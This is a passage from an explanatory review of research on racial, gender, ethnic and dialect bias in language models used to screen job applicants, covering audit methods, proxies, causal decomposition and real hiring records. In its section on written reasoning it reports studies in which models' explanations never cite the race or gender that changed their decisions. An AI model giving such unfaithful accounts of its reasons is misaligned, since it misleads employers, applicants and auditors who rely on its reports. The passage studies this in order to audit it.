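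Colleges also differ in prestige and other ways, so the gap alone does not prove that the models inferred race. The edit provides stronger evidence, because it was derived from names yet reduced the college gap in all four models. In Gemma 3 12B it reversed the gap, to 2.1 points in favour of the Georgetown and Emory candidates.

### What the edit costs

Karvonen and Marks used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, to check for damage to general ability. Scores fell by 0.1 percentage points for Mistral Small, 0.5 for Gemma 2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma 3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B. Whether a model still recognises the better candidate matters more to an employer, and MMLU does not measure that.

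The edit also changed how many people the models accepted. With the Meta text, Mistral Small's acceptance rate for Black candidates fell from 46 to 33 percent, about the same as its rate for White candidates. Gemma 3 12B's rates rose to 67 percent for both groups, from 48 percent for White candidates and 59 percent for Black candidates. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to correcting bias, but Gemma's gap could have been closed without raising the rate for Black candidates, which was already higher. An employer who made this edit would need to check the cut-off again.

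### Whether written reasoning reveals the bias

Karvonen and Marks checked whether the model's explanations revealed bias. They searched the explanations for keywords and had GPT-4o review them wherever the gap was significant. No explanation mentioned race or gender. They also examined Claude Sonnet 4 with its built-in reasoning switched on, in a setting where it favoured Black candidates and women by 10 to 11 points. For 63 résumés, changing the name changed the decision, but the reasoning never mentioned the candidate's race or gender.

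One of these résumés came from a military technology specialist. When the name was Tamika Williams, the model reasoned that the candidate's skills were transferable and recommended an interview. When the name was Todd Baker, it counted the mainly government and military experience against the candidate and recommended rejection. Each explanation sounds reasonable alone, so the inconsistency is visible only when the two are compared.

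In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of comparison. A language model read sample applications and proposed details that might affect decisions, and the researchers generated versions that differed in each detail. They called a bias unverbalized if the detail significantly changed decisions but the model cited it in its reasoning in no more than 30 percent of the pairs where the decision changed. On Karvonen and Marks's résumé data, they found unverbalized biases favouring women in five of seven models and favouring Black-associated names in five. The gaps were about 3 to 5 points. The researchers call these lower bounds, but reporting only significant results tends to exaggerate effect sizes. A third of the biases reported across their hiring, loan and university admissions tests had 95 percent intervals that included zero.

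Models differ in how often their reasoning mentions demographic details. Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning cited one race-related detail in 67.5 percent of responses, while GPT-4.1's cited it in 6 percent. A mention does not prove that the detail influenced the decision, since Grok's responses sometimes mentioned a loan applicant's background only to dismiss it as irrelevant. Training a model to reason may not make it more likely to mention the biases that affect its decisions. On loan applications, the reasoning model QwQ-32B had as many unverbalized biases as a related model without such training.

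A model's reasoning can also carry a bias without mentioning it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave some of Karvonen and Marks's prompts to Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model. For each of eight résumés, they generated 500 chains of reasoning per name and grouped similar sentences. Some sentences, such as those calling the candidate overqualified, made rejection more likely. Sentences that helped a candidate tended to appear more often for Black women, and harmful ones more often for White men, although the correlation was weak (0.25). On average, differences in which sentences appeared accounted for 77.5 percent of the gap between these two groups, according to a regression that was significant for only five of the eight résumés. This result suggests that an auditor could learn more by comparing many explanations across names than by searching one for a mention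 of race.

Asking a model for reasons does not reliably reduce bias. It reduced the racial gaps with the Meta text, but *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) found that average bias across 18 models tended to rise when they had to give a rationale, although some models became less biased.

### Why a bare prompt can miss the gap

In *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching*, Iso, Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2025) had 12 models rate how well résumés matched real job descriptions, and reported no effect of gender or race for GPT-4o. This is compatible with the gaps Karvonen and Marks found in the same model, because Iso and colleagues used a different prompt and a statistical method that sets small effects to exactly zero. Their zeros therefore do not rule out a slight preference.

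Another explanation, the lower acceptance rate, accounts for only a small part of the increase in the racial gap. A name can change only close decisions, and the Meta text probably made more decisions close by lowering Mistral Small's acceptance rate from 87 percent on the bare prompt to 40 percent. If candidates' underlying scores follow a bell curve and the name shifts them by a fixed amount, this drop would raise the racial gap from 1.9 points to about 3.5. The actual gap was 11.6 points, so the added text must also have changed how strongly the model responded to the names.

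The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash support this conclusion. In Gao and colleagues' test, it accepted 40 percent of candidates and favoured Black names by 0.37 points. With the Meta text, it accepted 49 percent and favoured Black names by 8.4 points. Gao and colleagues' prompts also gave the employer's name and location, so those details alone probably don't produce a large gap. But the candidates and jobs differed too, and no experiment has separated all these influences. Vohra and Ravikiran's null results in hiring likewise come from their own prompts and profiles, so they do not establish that the same models would be fair in an employer's system.

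Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with company text on the leading models of late 2026. An employer would need to test its own system even if someone had, using its actual prompt, postings and past applications with the names changed. The test should keep the system's reasoning setting and apply the employer's own cut-off before comparing selection rates. It should also cover pay, because *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) adds to the evidence that models can favour women in hiring but recommend lower pay for them. The employer should test again after any change to the prompt, even one meant to make the system fairer. With the Meta text, GPT-4o favoured Black candidates by 1.3 to 9.6 points, depending only on which anti-bias instruction the prompt contained.

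## Clues to identity other than names

An employer who deletes names and pronouns from every résumé before giving it to a language model will pass any test that swaps names. But the résumés still contain proxies, which are details that reveal group membership without stating it. For example, a volunteer at a mosque is probably Muslim, and a former captain of a women's football team is probably a woman. If the model rates applicants lower because of either detail, a name-swapping test won't detect the harm to them.

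Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) recall in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* that Amazon abandoned an older screening tool that had learned from records of mostly male hiring to penalise terms more common among women. There is also evidence that proxies survive redaction and can affect language models. Gaebler and colleagues could still predict race and gender from applications without names, and Karvonen and Marks found models that favoured candidates from historically Black colleges.

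An auditor can look for bias by changing clues such as languages or hobbies instead of names. The results are harder to interpret, because these clues can also be reasons to hire someone.

### Languages, activities and hobbies

Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tried this in Singapore with 18 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. They collected 100 job descriptions from 20 occupations, leaving out any that required a particular language, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a nameless résumé for each one. Every résumé had minor weaknesses, so that an added detail could raise or lower its score.

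The researchers then added a section on languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies to signal a gender and one of four ethnic groups (Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian). One section for a Chinese man listed Mandarin, a robotics club, repairing electronics as a volunteer and building computers. One section for an Indian woman listed Tamil, classical Indian dance, teaching dance to girls and sewing traditional outfits. With five versions for each of the eight combinations of ethnic group and gender, the 100 originals became 4,000 variants.

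The models could reliably identify each applicant's intended ethnicity and gender. The researchers measured this with the F1 score, which is close to 1 only if a model finds most members of each group and is usually right when it assigns someone to that group. Scores ranged from 0.925 to 0.997 for ethnicity and from 0.911 to 0.980 for gender. Thirty-two professionals in Singapore did about as well, scoring 1.00 for ethnicity and 0.96 for gender.

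Tan and colleagues removed the details one kind at a time to find out which ones mattered. The table shows the results for Gemini 3 Flash.

| Details on the résumé | F1 for ethnicity | F1 for gender |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Languages | 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.47 |
| Languages and activities | 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.77 |
| Languages, activities and volunteering | 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.86 |
| All four | 0.97 | 0.98 |

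Languages alone were enough to reveal ethnicity but said nothing about gender, which the model inferred from the other details.

The next test was whether the details affected decisions. Each model compared every variant with the original résumé, which had no such section. It saw the pair in both orders and could declare a tie. With ties counted as half a win and results averaged over all models, Chinese variants won about 63 percent of comparisons, Caucasian variants 60 percent, Malay variants 59 percent and Indian variants 58 percent. Every group therefore did better with the section than without it, including Malay and Indian applicants, who were at a disadvantage compared with Chinese and Caucasian applicants.

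These gaps are small, but the order of the groups was fairly consistent across models. The researchers ranked the eight groups within each model, with 1 as the best. Chinese men had the best average rank both in the comparisons (1.32) and when the models scored each résumé separately from 1 to 100 (2.25). Indian applicants did worst in the comparisons and Malay women did worst in the scores, each with an average rank of about 6.6. Men ranked above women in all four ethnic groups in the scores, but only among Chinese and Caucasian applicants in the comparisons.

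Some of the advantage could reflect apparent skills, since a robotics club might be a good reason to hire an engineer. Tan and colleagues therefore tested four models on résumés that differed from the originals only in the languages listed. All four chose the Chinese variant most often. Its lead over the lowest group ranged from 0.8 percentage points with Mistral Small to 13.3 with GPT-5-mini. Hobbies and activities cannot be the whole explanation, but the advantage could still reflect the usefulness of Mandarin. About three quarters of Singapore's population is Chinese, so an employee who speaks Mandarin could serve more customers even if the advertisement doesn't require it.

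Average bias was slightly higher when models had to explain their decisions. The average gap between the best- and worst-placed groups rose from 6.5 to 7.2 percentage points, but it widened in nine models and narrowed in the other nine.

### Résumés that list only English

Tan and colleagues always removed languages last, so their test could not show whether activities and hobbies reveal ethnicity when languages are absent. This matters to employers, who can automatically delete the line that lists languages.

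Chen and Xiao tested the effect of ethnic clues using 20 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney, all of which listed English as the only language. They used 31 versions of each résumé, for a total of 620. One version contained no ethnic clues. The other 30 covered five backgrounds (Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian and Vietnamese) and three strengths of clue, with two texts for each combination. The strongest clues were explicit, the middle ones came from community involvement, and the weakest were subtle hints.

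Nine open-weight models identified the intended background 75.7 percent of the time overall. They were always right when the clues were explicit, but with the faintest clues, accuracy ranged from 8.6 to 69.0 percent across models. An audit that used only obvious clues would have missed this difference between models. To prevent such inferences, an employer would have to delete whole passages about community work and interests, including any evidence of leadership they contain.

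Recognising a candidate's background did not noticeably change the models' assessments. The gap between Anglo candidates and other candidates was less than 0.13 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Most models shortlisted everyone, so little could be learned from their shortlisting decisions.

The only large gap came from Chen and Xiao's forced choices between résumés. The models also tended to prefer résumés with a section on activities to résumés without one. They chose the résumé with the section 64.8 percent of the time when the section had no ethnic clues, and between 58.8 and 63.4 percent of the time when it did, depending on the background. Chen and Xiao attribute this to a preference for fuller résumés. That would explain why the models preferred résumés with an activities section, but not why they chose the neutral version most often.

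Forced choices cannot explain the gaps in the Singapore study, because its models could declare ties. The two studies used different models and clues, and only the Singapore résumés varied the applicant's languages.

### Clues that a writing model adds

When a chatbot writes an applicant's résumé, it may add a clue to the applicant's identity that was not in the original facts. Leininger and colleagues took 30 anonymous profiles from a German job-matching company and combined each with 40 names, half women's and half men's. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and three sizes of Qwen 3 turned every combination into a German résumé. The researchers then deleted the names, converted masculine and feminine job titles to a common form, and trained a simple statistical model to guess the name's gender from the remaining words.

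The statistical model was right for 87.7 percent of Gemini's résumés, 82.5 percent of GPT-4o-mini's and 67.0 percent of those from the middle-sized Qwen model, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. It could barely distinguish German names from Turkish ones.

The strongest clue was the word *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral term for a specialist, which the models used more often for women. For men, GPT-4o-mini tended to write *Fachmann*, the masculine term, and Gemini tended to write *Profi*, short for "professional". The clean-up had merged *Fachmann* with the feminine *Fachfrau* but left *Fachkraft* as a separate word. Merging all three would have removed GPT-4o-mini's most reliable clue, although weaker ones might have remained.

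Leininger and colleagues did not test whether a screening model would treat the two kinds of résumé differently, and they stress that being able to recover gender from a résumé does not prove discrimination. They suggest that applicants leave their names out of the prompt when asking a model for help.

### Dialect

Dialect probably reveals more in interview transcripts and messages than in résumés, which tend to be formal. The main early study is *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024). It adapted the matched-guise technique from sociolinguistics, in which people listen to recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. The researchers gave 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, prompts that never mentioned race but contained short texts, such as tweets, in either African American English or standard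 American English. One text began "I be so happy" in the first dialect and "I am so happy" in the second.

The adjectives that GPT-4 linked most strongly with writers of African American English were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the researchers asked about African Americans directly, the top adjectives were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". The models also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. An audit that only stated the applicant's race could have missed this strong bias against the dialect. But the job test gave the models only a sample of someone's language, so it does not show how much dialect would matter alongside a full application.

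In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) repeated part of the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model, which are newer than Hofmann and colleagues' models but well behind the current ones. The models rated 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same meaning on 12 traits, such as intelligence, politeness and laziness. Standard English generally received higher ratings for good traits and lower ratings for bad ones. When the models rated tweets separately, they rated standard English 0.59 to 0.69 standard deviations more articulate. Putting both tweets in the same prompt generally widened the gaps, by an average of 52 percent for DeepSeek-V3. Rozado found a similar contrast between ratings and direct comparisons of men and women.

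Stating which dialect each tweet used often widened the gaps in these comparisons. Kondapally and colleagues say this contradicts the earlier study by Hofmann and colleagues, but the two studies tested different things. Hofmann and colleagues asked about a racial group without showing any dialect, while Kondapally and colleagues labelled the dialect of a text that the model could also read. When the models rated tweets one at a time, the label reduced the bias in two of the three models.

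*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) covered seven regional dialects. Every model tested associated dialect speakers with negative adjectives and showed the same bias in decisions about them. Explicitly calling someone a dialect speaker increased bias more than showing the dialect itself did. Developers may have trained models to be careful about race without making them equally careful about dialect.

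### Which differences should count

Experience usually bears on how well someone does a job, and an address or a second language sometimes does, but a name does not. If a model scores men higher than women because the men have more experience, the gap may be lawful, provided the employer can show that this criterion is job-related and consistent with business necessity. An auditor therefore needs to know the cause of a gap as well as its size.

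Swapping names leaves men and women with the same qualifications, so it cannot show how a model responds when qualifications differ between groups. For *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) generated 60,884 résumés that reproduce the differences between groups in the US workforce. They drew gender, race, age, state and education from a national census survey, estimated years of experience from a long-running household study, and added names typical of each group. The résumés cover nurses, schoolteachers, software developers, accountants and construction labourers. A model scored each résumé from 0 to 100 for its occupation.

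The researchers divided the details into qualifications (education and experience) and proxies (name and address). For gender, let *S(a, b, c)* be the average score that applicants would get if their gender were *a*, their qualifications were those typical of gender *b*, and their proxies were those typical of gender *c*. With *m* for men and *w* for women:

*total effect = S(m, m, m) − S(w, w, w)*

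*direct effect = S(m, w, w) − S(w, w, w)*

*indirect effect = S(m, m, m) − S(m, w, w)*

The total effect is the whole difference that gender makes. The direct effect is what remains if gender changes but the qualifications and proxies stay as they were. The indirect effect comes from changing the qualifications and proxies, and it has two parts:

*effect through qualifications = ½ × {[S(m, m, w) − S(m, w, w)] + [S(m, m, m) − S(m, w, m)]}*

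*effect through proxies = ½ × {[S(m, w, m) − S(m, w, w)] + [S(m, m, m) − S(m, m, w)]}*

Each formula averages two calculations because the effect of better qualifications might depend on the name and address. The direct effect and the two indirect parts add up to the total.

Suppose a model produces these averages:

| Gender | Qualifications | Name and address | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | women's | women's | 70 |
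| Men | women's | women's | 70 |
| Men | men's | women's | 67 |
| Men | women's | men's | 73 |
| Men | men's | men's | 70 |

The direct effect is 70 − 70 = 0. The effect through qualifications is ½ × [(67 − 70) + (70 − 73)] = −3, and the effect through proxies is ½ × [(73 − 70) + (70 − 67)] = +3, so the total is zero. An auditor who compared only the averages, which are 70 for both men and women, would find no gap. But the women in this example are better qualified, and the model cancels their advantage by giving a man three points more than an equally qualified woman because of his name and address.

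### What PopResume found

Yu and colleagues tested four models on text and four on images of résumés, with and without photographs. Across the five occupations, and with separate tests for gender and race, this made 120 cases. They describe five patterns, and a case can fit more than one:

| Pattern | Cases |
|---|---|
| A direct effect, although the résumé neither stated nor showed gender or race | 49 of 80 |
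| Direct and indirect effects that cancelled out | 6 of 120 |
| An effect through qualifications only | 6 of 120 |
| An effect through proxies only | 6 of 120 |
| Effects through both qualifications and proxies | 53 of 120 |

Most of the overall gaps were small. The total effect was less than one point in 102 of the 120 cases.

Llama 3.1 8B's scores for teachers fit the third pattern. The model favoured men by 0.98 points, of which 0.83 came through qualifications, and neither of the other effects was significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's scores for software developers fit the fourth pattern. The model favoured applicants who were not White by 0.77 points, almost entirely through names and addresses.

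GPT-4o-mini's scores for male and female software developers differed by only 0.03 points, which chance could explain, but larger effects had nearly cancelled out. Qualifications favored men by 1.63 points, while proxies favored women by 0.78 points and the direct effect of gender favored women by another 0.88.

Photographs sometimes made a large difference. When InternVL2-8B scored construction labourers from images, it favoured men by 0.07 points without photographs and 7.16 points with them. Nearly all of the larger gap was a direct effect, which makes sense because a photograph reveals gender and the researchers did not count it among the proxies.

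The direct effects for résumés without photographs are much less convincing. The text of those résumés depends on gender only through the name, state, education and experience. A direct effect is what remains when all four stay the same, so it should be zero. Yu and colleagues suggest that models infer gender from details such as the name and then use it, but that would be an indirect effect through the name.

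The estimation method is a more likely explanation. To keep the calculations stable, the researchers grouped first names into typically male, typically female and neutral, states into four regions, and education into three levels, with associate's and bachelor's degrees in the same level. If the model scores those two degrees differently and men and women hold them in different proportions, the resulting gap can be miscounted as a direct effect. The method also requires estimating how men with typically female names would score, although few men have such names. The 49 cases are therefore weak evidence of direct discrimination. GPT-4o-mini's 0.88 points are probably due partly to the proxies and partly to the qualifications, so the exact size of each effect is uncertain.

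### Whether a criterion is fair

Even with better estimates, researchers would still have to decide whether a detail is a qualification or a proxy. Yu and colleagues call the effect through names and addresses "redlining", a term for denying people services such as loans because of their neighbourhood, but the address in their résumés is only a US state. Nurses and public-school teachers generally need a licence valid in the state where they work, so a hospital or school might have good reason to prefer applicants from its own state.

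Career breaks and racial discrimination by earlier employers both leave applicants with fewer years of experience to list. If the missing years don't affect performance, there is no business reason to deduct points for them, even though the calculation attributes the resulting gap in scores to qualifications.

In the worked example, suppose that one of the three points for men's proxies comes from the name and two come from the address. If address is an unfair criterion, the model gives men three points they should not have. If address is fair, only the point for the name is improper, and the legitimate effects add up to −3 + 2 = −1. The résumés and scores are the same in both cases, so no amount of data can settle whether address is a fair criterion. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this is a normative question and that other auditors may group the details differently. An auditor could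 report the effects of name, address, education and experience separately, so that an employer or a court can decide which of them to allow.

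## Experiments on the steps around the screening decision

A model's score is one step in a longer process. The applicant may have used a chatbot to write the résumé that the model scores. A recruiter may then accept or overrule the score, and the results of past hires may influence later decisions. *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency* (Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke, 2026) suggests that language models may have their largest effects before any of these steps, by changing who chooses to apply.

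### Models that write the résumé

*Automating inequality?*, published in *PNAS* in November 2026, followed gender bias from the writing of a résumé to its assessment. According to Antipov (2026), in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*, six models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.1, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek 3.2) wrote 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations in the United States. The requests differed only in the applicant's gender. The models then rated the candidates and recommended salaries, which were 1.6 percent lower on average for women.

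In women's résumés, the models more often stressed friendliness and a willingness to help colleagues or take on extra duties, which rarely lead to promotion. After the researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct references to gender, a separate program still correctly identified from the wording whether a model had written the résumé for a man or a woman 81 percent of the time.

Leininger and colleagues could also recover gender from German résumés, but they found no broad difference between men's and women's résumés in length or in the number of words associated with ambition or warmth, possibly because they gave the models complete career profiles. In the *PNAS* study, the differences in content shrank when the request included details of the applicant's education and experience.

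A model that writes a résumé from few facts has to make up the rest, and what it makes up can differ by gender. Stanford University's *Researchers uncover AI bias against older working women* (2025) reports that ChatGPT portrayed women as younger and less experienced than men, even when given the same information. An auditor who took those résumés at face value would attribute the resulting gap in scores to qualifications that a model had made up.

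### How opposite gaps cancel out

In the *PNAS* study, men and women received almost the same scores on average across all 98 occupations. But women scored about 2.7 percent lower than men in occupations where they hold at most 10 percent of the jobs, and higher by about the same amount where they hold more than 80 percent. In a simulated first round of hiring for occupations that are less than 10 percent female, women were 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to pass.

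To see how such gaps disappear, suppose that half of the men in a mostly male occupation pass the screen, and that a mostly female occupation is its exact mirror image:

| Occupation | Men who pass | Women who pass | Selection gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly male | 4,500 of 9,000 (50.0%) | 452 of 1,000 (45.2%) | 4.8 points in favour of men |
| Mostly female | 452 of 1,000 (45.2%) | 4,500 of 9,000 (50.0%) | 4.8 points in favour of women |
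| Both together | 4,952 of 10,000 (49.5%) | 4,952 of 10,000 (49.5%) | none |

The zero in the last row doesn't help a woman who applies to be a roofer, because she competes only with other applicants for roofing jobs. Auditing each occupation separately would reveal the gaps only if the auditor reported their size, because the impact ratio is 0.90 in both occupations and each passes the four-fifths rule.

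In SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), a collection of comments from outside experts, Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School suggests that this cancellation explains why earlier studies contradicted one another. It probably explains some of the disagreement, since a study's average depends on the occupations it covers. But it cannot explain all of it, because Rozado found that chat models favoured women in nearly all of 70 professions, including mostly male ones. In both studies, though, models tended to treat women more favourably in occupations that employ more women.

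The researchers also separated the effect of the wording from the effect of the applicant's gender. Models could score an identical résumé differently when only the stated gender changed, and the wording that models had chosen for men and women also affected scores. An audit that swaps names on a fixed résumé measures only the effect of gender. Scoring remained biased even when the models had more facts about the applicant. Instructing the models to be gender-neutral changed almost nothing, but instructing them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20 percent.

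These results come from English-language résumés of invented people, whereas real applicants supply their own facts and can correct a draft. The main experiment also stated the applicant's gender outright, which few American résumés do. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), names did not always produce the same pattern as explicit statements of gender.

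Rewriting résumés can change who gets an interview even without any difference between groups. In *Resume optimization with large language models disrupts candidate rankings in recruitment*, Pappalardo (2026) had three open-weight models tailor real résumés to real job postings in eight occupations, then ranked the rewritten résumés by their similarity to the posting. In a pool of 20 candidates, one round of rewriting replaced more than half of the top five, while shuffling the whole pool at random would replace 75 percent on average. Between 37 and 74 percent of the rewritten sentences contained material that the original résumé did not support. When that material was removed or replaced, more than a third of the original top five were still displaced.

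Pappalardo did not compare demographic groups. But if one group used chatbots more than another, or received worse drafts from them, a ranking this sensitive to wording could turn that difference into a selection gap. In Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?*, two commercial recruitment platforms scored generic AI-written CVs above human-written ones, which is some reason to take the possibility seriously. An auditor could test for it by having a model rewrite each group's test résumés before the screening model scores them.

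### People who decide with a model's advice

Employers often say that a person makes the final decision. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested whether that person corrects a biased recommendation. Their 528 participants screened candidates for 16 high- and low-status occupations. Names and affinity-group memberships signalled that a candidate was White, Black, Hispanic or Asian, and the researchers controlled résumé quality.

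Participants made some decisions alone and others with recommendations from a simulated AI, which let the researchers set the bias themselves. Some recommendations had no racial preference, while others favoured a particular group to a degree based partly on estimates of bias in real systems.

Without recommendations, or with unbiased ones, participants chose candidates from all groups at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants favoured it too, up to 90 percent of the time. Under certain conditions, the bias also affected the choices of participants who considered the recommendations poor or unimportant.

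Some participants took an implicit association test before the screening. The test uses reaction times to measure how closely a person associates, for example, a racial group with high status. Taking it made them up to 13 percent more likely to choose candidates who did not fit common stereotypes about race and status. This is a modest gain compared with the effect of the biased advice, and it does not show that the test would keep working on a recruiter who screens candidates every day.

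The experiment makes it easy to follow the model's advice. When candidates are about equally good, a recommendation may be the only reason to prefer one of them, and nobody in the study had to work with the person they chose. A recruiter who knows the team or has interviewed the candidates might disagree with the model more often. However, *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024) cites earlier research suggesting that even experienced recruiters who are sceptical of AI may accept its feedback by default when its recommendations are inconsistent.

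How much of a model's bias reaches the final decision depends on how much the recommendation changes a candidate's chances. If the reviewer treats the groups alike apart from the recommendation:

*final selection gap = gap in recommendation rates × (share of recommended candidates accepted − share of other candidates accepted)*

Suppose a model recommends 60 of 100 White candidates and 40 of 100 equally qualified Black candidates. A reviewer who accepts 80 percent of the recommended candidates and 30 percent of the others selects 60 White candidates (48 + 12) and 50 Black candidates (32 + 18). The gap in favour of White candidates falls from 20 percentage points to 10. The impact ratio for Black candidates rises from 0.67 to 0.83, so the whole process passes the four-fifths rule even though the model's recommendations alone fail it. If the reviewer accepted every recommended candidate and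 nobody else, the gap would stay at 20 points.

A reviewer can also add their own bias, so the final decisions could favor one group even if the model recommended both equally. An auditor therefore cannot tell from the score alone what happens to applicants once a person is involved. They would need both the recommendations and the final decisions, and ideally some cases that recruiters decided without seeing a recommendation.

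### Models that learn from their own hires

The experiments described so far start with a bias the model already has. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can form a new one. They adapted a game in which human players had hired people for a fictional city. The applicants belonged to four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki, so no player could have learned stereotypes about them beforehand.

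In each of the game's 40 rounds, one applicant from each group applies for a job. The player hires one of them, learns whether the hire succeeded, and earns a point if so. The jobs fall into four classes, represented by doctors, lawyers, childcare aides and janitors. Every applicant has a 90 percent chance of success in every job, but the player does not know this.

A short run of vacancies for doctors shows how chance can create a stereotype. Suppose the player always chooses the group with the best record so far, and tries an untested group only if no other has succeeded:

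| Vacancy | Group hired | Result | Record as doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tufa | failure | Tufa 0 of 1 |
| 2 | Aima | success | Tufa 0 of 1, Aima 1 of 1 |
| 3 | Aima | success | Tufa 0 of 1, Aima 2 of 2 |
| 4 | Aima | failure | Tufa 0 of 1, Aima 2 of 3 |
| 5 | Aima | success | Tufa 0 of 1, Aima 3 of 4 |

Both groups have had one failure, but only the Tufa are never hired again, so their record can't improve. The player never hires a Reku or Weki doctor either. Early good luck also excludes groups. If the first Tufa doctor had succeeded, which happens nine times in ten, the player would have kept hiring Tufa doctors and never tried the other groups.

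Wu and colleagues measured the result with a stratification index, which shows how far each group is concentrated in one class of job:

*stratification index = 2 − average over the groups of [−Σ (share of the group's jobs in a class × log₂ of that share)]*

The index is 0 if every group's jobs are spread evenly over the four classes, and 2 if each group has all its jobs in one class. A group with ten jobs contributes 1.08 if eight are in one class and one is in each of two others, and 1.53 if nine are in one class and one is in another.

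Each model played 30 games in each version of the prompt, with its earlier choices and their results in the conversation.

| Decision-maker | Stratification index |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.25 |
| Human players | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, reasoning in writing | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

Random assignment does not score zero, because about ten jobs per group are too few to come out even. Across the most advanced model from each developer, the average was 1.39, well above the human players, although Qwen's 0.89 is statistically indistinguishable from the human result. Newer and larger models stratified more than their predecessors. Claude Sonnet 4's index was more than eight times that of Claude 3 Haiku when both answered directly. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the result does not show whether the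 trend has continued.

Wu and colleagues tested whether the models had preferences before play began by comparing each group's mix of jobs across games, on a scale where 0 means the same mix every time. The models averaged 0.52 and people 0.47, which suggests that most of the stereotypes formed during play. The evidence is weaker for the two models that stratified most. If a group landed almost entirely in one randomly chosen class in each game, its class would match between two games only a quarter of the time, and the measure would be at least about 0.6. It was lower for both models, at 0.48 for o3 and 0.30 for Claude Sonnet 4 when it answered directly. The published prompt lists the groups in the same order in every round, so the order or the sound of the names may have influenced these models.

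Every choice has the same chance of success, so a player's expected total is 36 points whether or not the player sorts the groups in this way. An employer who tracked only whether hires worked out would not notice the stratification.

The most effective remedy changed the models' objective. Wu and colleagues offered a bonus of one point for the first hire from a group in a class of jobs, half a point for the second, a third of a point for the third, and so on. Almost every model then spread the groups across job classes more evenly than random assignment would, though Gemini did not. Asking the models to be fair helped less. Outside the game, the bonus could reduce the number of successful hires if applicants from different groups actually differed in relevant training.

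Giving more information about the applicants also lowered the index. In a version about placing refugees in cities, adding age and education lowered it by 0.70 on average, while hair colour and tattoo shape lowered it by 0.42. Real résumés contain far more relevant information than the game did, so stratification in actual hiring may be weaker. Employers also wait months to learn how a hire turned out, and the outcome is rarely a simple success or failure.

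This risk applies to systems that keep a record of earlier hires or that employers retrain on outcomes. A model that scores each résumé in a new session has no such record and cannot learn from earlier hires in this way. Testing the score before deployment would not detect the stereotype, because it would not have formed yet. An auditor could run the system through many simulated sequences of hires and measure how the groups are distributed across jobs within each sequence before averaging. If the Tufa become doctors in one run and janitors in the next, the average over all runs would show no gap even though every run was segregated.

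## Records of real applicants and deployed hiring systems

Most of the results so far come from experiments in which researchers chose the applicants, the prompt or both. Hiring records instead show what happened to real job applicants. Few companies share such records, and the largest set that outside researchers have analysed comes from a system that is not a language model.

### Four million applications to one vendor

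Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied pymetrics, a company that screens applicants with online games. Its records run from December 2018 to December 2022 and contain 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. About half of these employers had annual revenues above $5 billion.

The pymetrics software assesses applicants using games rather than résumés. Applicants play 12 or 16 games intended to measure traits such as appetite for risk, processing speed and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trains a conventional machine-learning model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. The model scores each applicant between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommends those who score above 0.5. Employers are unlikely to consider the others.

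Bommasani and colleagues counted a position as having adverse impact on a group if the group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. They also corrected for the number of positions they tested.

| Group | Recommended, all positions together | Positions with enough data | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications sent to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
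| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

Across all positions, the impact ratio for Black applicants is 52.5 / 58.3 = 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. An earlier analysis by pymetrics also combined all positions and found no gap large enough to prompt scrutiny. But about a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to positions that failed the rule. The correction reduced the number of positions showing adverse impact on Black applicants from 136 to 82. It is designed to keep false alarms to about 5 percent of flagged positions, or about four of the 82.

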